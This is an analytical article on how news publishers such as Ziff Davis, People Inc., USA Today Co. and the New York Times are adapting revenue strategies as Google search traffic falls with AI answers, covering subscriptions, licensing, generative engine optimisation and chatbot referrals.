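Publishers' revenue can fall less than their traffic, partly because search visitors tend to earn them less than other visitors do. Mike Reed called search visitors USA Today Co.'s lowest-value users, based on what advertisers pay to reach them. Suppose a site gets 40 of every 100 visits through Google, and earns 1 cent from each of those and 4 cents from each of the rest. If it loses 40% of its Google visits, its traffic falls by 16% but its revenue falls by about 6%.

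"We're not planning on a search recovery," Vivek Shah, chief executive of Ziff Davis, told analysts in November, according to Rijo (2026), in *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic*. The company, which owns CNET, IGN and PCMag, now gets roughly half as many Google referrals as it did two years ago, because the 37% drop followed one of about 23% the year before. Not all of the company's decline comes from search, since its health business shrank by 9.5% because MedPage Today, a site for doctors, lost market share.

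People Inc.'s Google traffic has fallen by 70% in two years, according to *People Inc.、検索流入70%減でも増収 非セッション型収益が全体の43%に* (久遠, 2026). Google once supplied about two-thirds of visits to the company's main brands. Yet digital revenue in its publishing business rose by $5 million, while print revenue fell by $25 million, leaving total publishing revenue down $20 million. Rijo notes that this was the twelfth quarter in a row of digital growth.

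The growth came from licensing revenue, though, which rose by about $17 million. Revenue from the rest of the digital business fell by about $12 million, or 5%. People Inc. has made up for the revenue it lost as visits fell, mostly by licensing its articles to other companies and only partly by finding new ways to reach readers.

At USA Today Co., total revenue fell by about $41 million and digital revenue by about $13 million, so roughly two-thirds of the decline came from outside the digital business. Indirect advertising, the kind most exposed to search, lost about $12 million. If search caused a third of that, the same share the company gave for its second-quarter advertising shortfall, it cost about $4 million, or a tenth of the total decline. Editor and Publisher reports that Reed attributed the company's new $100 million cost-cutting programme to inflation and changes in search. The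 savings are about six times what search would cost in a year at that rate, so they must also be meant to cover the decline of print.

### Subscriptions

Even investors in the New York Times, the publisher that others most want to resemble, have become nervous about search. The Times added about 280,000 digital subscribers in the second quarter of 2026, fewer than the 295,300 analysts had expected. Its chief executive, Meredith Kopit Levien, said, without naming Google, that traffic from a few large technology companies kept shrinking and that the Times could not escape the effects. *AIが幕を下ろすグーグルとの「共生」* (2026), an article in the Japanese business magazine FACTA, reports that the shares fell by more than 16% at one point on the day of the results.

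The New York Times had missed the forecast by only 5%, and its advertising revenue was better than expected. In the third quarter it added 420,000 digital subscribers, bringing its total to 13.8 million, according to Editor and Publisher's *The New York Times adds 420,000 digital subscribers*. Revenue rose 9.7% to $768.5 million. The Times wants 15 million subscribers by the end of 2027, so it needs to add about 240,000 each quarter, or somewhat more if print subscribers keep leaving. It could reach that goal even at the second quarter's disappointing pace.

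These results don't prove that the Times is safe, because losing search visitors affects a subscription business slowly. A hypothetical newspaper has 100,000 subscribers. Each month 2% of them cancel and 2,000 new ones join, half of whom discovered the paper through Google. If Google visits fall by 40%, only 1,600 people join each month. After a year the paper still has about 95,700 subscribers, and a small price rise would offset the lost revenue. But the number of subscribers keeps falling towards 80,000, where cancellations and new subscriptions balance again.

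USA Today Co. has relied on higher prices. Its digital-only subscriptions fell 16% in the year to the end of June, to 1.44 million, but revenue from them rose 6.8% in the second quarter because the average subscriber paid 34% more, PPC Land reports. Part of that increase came from dropping deep discounts and removing subscriptions that brought in little. Kristin Roberts, who runs the media division, said the company would not expect such growth "indefinitely". The average payment reached a record $10.82 a month in the third quarter, only 3% more than in the second, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *USA TODAY (TDAY) Q3 2026* (2026).

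By contrast, Newsquest, the company's British local newspaper group, had 23% more digital subscriptions than a year earlier, while the average payment fell 5% to $5.70. Those changes suggest its subscription revenue rose by about a sixth. Newsquest started from a small base, with 155,000 subscriptions, but its results show that people will pay for local news online.

Tobitt reports that People Inc. began introducing digital subscriptions in the summer. These may be harder to sell than newspaper subscriptions, since readers can get recipes and gardening advice free from many other sites.

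### Newsletters, apps and video

Subscribers who open a publisher's app every morning don't need Google to find it. The Times sells Games, Cooking and sports products alongside its news, and some of its 13.8 million subscribers signed up for the crosswords or recipes. Few other publishers sell products as habit-forming as these.

Ziff Davis is putting more effort into apps, email, video and social commerce (selling products through social media). It has relaunched the app of RetailMeNot, its discount-code service. Shoppers who have the app can look for codes there instead of searching on Google, which could answer them before they reach RetailMeNot. Advertising revenue was still falling in the third quarter, so these projects haven't yet made up for the lost search visitors.

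Direct contact between publishers and readers appears to be growing. Southern reports that direct visits to the sites Chartbeat measures rose as search traffic fell.

People Inc. counts social video and events as non-session revenue, meaning digital income that doesn't depend on visits to its sites and so isn't reduced when Google answers a reader's question directly. This revenue reached about $124 million in the third quarter, or 43% of digital revenue. The company credits events and AI licensing for this revenue's growth. If all of its licensing revenue falls into this category, the rest, including events and social media, brought in about $71 million.

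Social video is also risky because it replaces dependence on Google search with dependence on TikTok, Instagram or YouTube, which Google owns. Any of these platforms can change what it recommends or how much it pays publishers.

### Commissions and sales to businesses

Many magazines earn affiliate revenue, a commission paid when a reader follows a link from a product review and buys something. Just before Black Friday, this revenue was growing at People Inc. and falling at Future, a British magazine company, according to Katz's *AI Shopping Is Booming. For Publishers, Is This an Opportunity or Reckoning?* (2026). A publisher can earn more in commissions from fewer visitors if enough of them intend to buy. But as more people use AI assistants to help choose products, publishers could lose both the visits and the commissions.

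USA Today Co. earns more from selling marketing services to small businesses than from digital advertising on its own sites. Its LocaliQ unit took in $106.3 million from its main services in the second quarter, compared with $79.8 million for digital advertising. It had 12,200 customers, paying an average of about $2,900 a month. The business doesn't need readers to arrive from Google, but its revenue was 9% lower than a year earlier, although it had risen 7% since the first quarter.

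### AI answers on publishers' own sites

Some publishers have added AI tools that answer readers' questions from their own articles. USA Today Co. uses one called DeeperDive, which it built with the advertising company Taboola. In its first eleven months, to August 2026, readers asked it more than 50 million questions. The average was about 150,000 a day, but the daily figure had passed 390,000 by the end of that period.

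At that rate, DeeperDive answers about 11 questions a month for every 100 of the company's American visitors. Reed said that pages with the tool kept readers on the site longer, earned more advertising revenue per visit and made people more interested in subscribing. He gave no figures for these gains, and digital advertising fell anyway. An answer tool can also only increase what a publisher earns from readers who reach its site.

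The company is also working with the data analysis firm Palantir to identify more of its anonymous visitors and match them with suitable advertisements, products and subscription offers. Its 2026 forecast excludes any gains from this work.

### What The Wall Street Journal planned in 2025

In August 2025, Ed Hyatt, the Journal's director of newsroom SEO, described how his team was preparing for "Google Zero". Guaglione reported that Hyatt expected the methods that help a page rank in ordinary search to help it appear in AI answers too, so the Journal focused on fast pages, clear layouts and labels that search engines could read. Hyatt also recommended covering a wider range of topics a reader might ask about, because AI systems split one question into many. He said the Journal was still trying to "figure out" how to optimise for AI.

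Hyatt also argued that "not every click is equal" and that publishers should bring readers into their own products. That part of his advice has held up well and is close to what Reed now tells investors. The expectation that ordinary SEO would be enough looks weaker, because a page can follow every technical rule and appear in an AI answer without getting a visit, and Google now shows summaries far more often than it did then.

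Publishers have also lost some control over how their work appears. In April 2026, after Google had begun rewriting headlines, Shelby Blackley, who works on search at The Athletic, the Times's sports site, told the Columbia Journalism Review, "It feels almost like all control is being taken away." But publishers now have an opt-out control and some figures on clicks from AI features, neither of which Hyatt had in 2025.

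Revenue at News Corp, the Journal's owner, rose 6% to $2.28 billion in the quarter to September, Rijo reports. But profit fell 40% to $18 million in its News Media division, which includes its British and Australian newspapers but not the Journal.

### Getting into the answers

Efforts to appear more often in AI answers are called generative engine optimisation, or GEO. Axios, an American news company, writes questions people are likely to ask, puts them to AI systems and counts how often its journalism appears in the answers. Ben Berkowitz, who oversees its newsroom AI operations, said the company concentrates on authority and that its short, bulleted articles suit language models well, according to Abu-Fadel.

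The Athletic and The Guardian are more cautious. "We have such little data across the industry that it's actually annoying," said Blackley, whose job title by October covered both SEO and AI search. Jessie Willms of The Guardian sees GEO as an addition to ordinary SEO and doesn't think newsrooms should prioritize it until they have done the basics.

GEO is hard to measure partly because the same question can produce different answers and sources each time. Suppose an AI system cites Axios 30% of the time. If Axios asks it 20 questions each week, it could easily get four citations one week and eight the next even if nothing has changed. To detect an improvement from 30% to 35% with reasonable confidence, Axios would have to ask about 1,400 questions before the change and another 1,400 afterwards.

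The AI systems also change during such a test. Ezra Eeman, who directs AI work at the news publishers' association WAN-IFRA, said that the most-cited source was once Wikipedia, then Reddit and YouTube. Citation patterns differ between AI companies too, and he has seen "countless playbooks" that contradict each other. A newsroom also has to guess which questions people ask, so it could improve its score on questions that few readers ask.

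Even a reliable method might bring in few visitors. Ziff Davis's pages appeared about 2.7 billion times in AI Overviews and AI Mode, nearly ten times its clicks from Google Search, which implies about 270 million clicks. If both figures cover the third quarter, the company would have had about 430 million clicks a year earlier, a loss of about 160 million.

Schwartz found click rates of 0.15% to about 0.7% for AI features. At those rates, 2.7 billion appearances would produce between 4 million and 19 million clicks, at most an eighth of what Ziff Davis lost. Those clicks are probably already included in the 270 million. PPC Land also warned that appearances and clicks are not directly comparable.

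Citations in AI answers may be valuable to publishers even if they don't bring clicks. Eeman suggested that a publisher could tell an AI company, "We are in 80% of answers," and ask for payment. Guaglione (2026) reported in *USA Today Co. is reformatting content to attract more AI licensing deals* that the company is working towards such deals by testing formats that AI programs can read more easily. But a publisher that wants to be paid usually has to be willing to block AI crawlers, and blocking the ones that look up pages makes citations less likely. Eeman's compromise is to protect premium articles and leave free ones open.

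### Visits from chatbots

Chatbots have replaced very little of the traffic that publishers lost from Google. Chartbeat's averages suggest that a North American publisher with a million pageviews a month would have received roughly 210,000 of them from search in the third quarter of 2025 and 120,000 a year later, a loss of 90,000. Chatbots together now supply fewer than 10,000. Even if they had supplied none a year earlier, that would replace at most 11% of the loss.

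The comparison is inexact because the chatbot figure covers publishers worldwide and Chartbeat probably counts Google Discover as search, but the gap is too wide for these differences to matter much. ChatGPT's referrals more than tripled in a year. If all chatbot traffic kept tripling, it would take about two more years to match what North American publishers lost in a single year. Chatbot companies have little reason to try to send that much traffic, since they compete by giving people complete answers.

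### Who is least able to adapt

Small publishers are losing search traffic fastest and have the fewest readers to spread the cost of new products across. A site with 5,000 pageviews a day, which Chartbeat would class as small, earns about $36,000 a year from advertising at $20 per thousand pageviews. If half its readers came from search and it lost 60% of them, its revenue would fall by nearly $11,000 a year. An app that cost $100,000 to build would use up almost three years of the site's advertising revenue from before that loss, but less than half an hour of USA Today Co.'s revenue.

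Owners of small sites can still start newsletters cheaply, and may know many of their readers personally. But they probably can't run large events, hire a video team or persuade Google to negotiate with them. Advertising-funded sites also have no subscription price to raise, whereas USA Today Co. could charge its subscribers more as its audience shrank.

A well-known publisher can have a subscription business and still struggle as search traffic falls. The Washington Post cut about a third of its staff in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Washington Post Cuts to Eliminate Sports, Book Sections* (2026). The cuts included more than 300 journalists. The research company EMARKETER reports that the Post's leaders explained the cuts by citing sustained losses, falling subscriptions and a drop of nearly 50% in search traffic over three years. They blamed generative AI for part of that drop.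 The Post had tried to build the same kind of business as the Times, but it was losing subscribers and search visitors at the same time, so neither could make up for the loss of the other.

USA Today Co. also linked its cost-cutting to search, but its announcement did not say how many jobs would go.

Local publishers may have an advantage in AI search. Eeman expects small outlets to appear in AI answers when few other sources have the information, such as a town council's decision on a school closure. An AI system can't easily replace the only newspaper that sent a reporter to the meeting. However, if the answer tells residents all they wanted to know, the newspaper may pay for the reporting without getting their visits.
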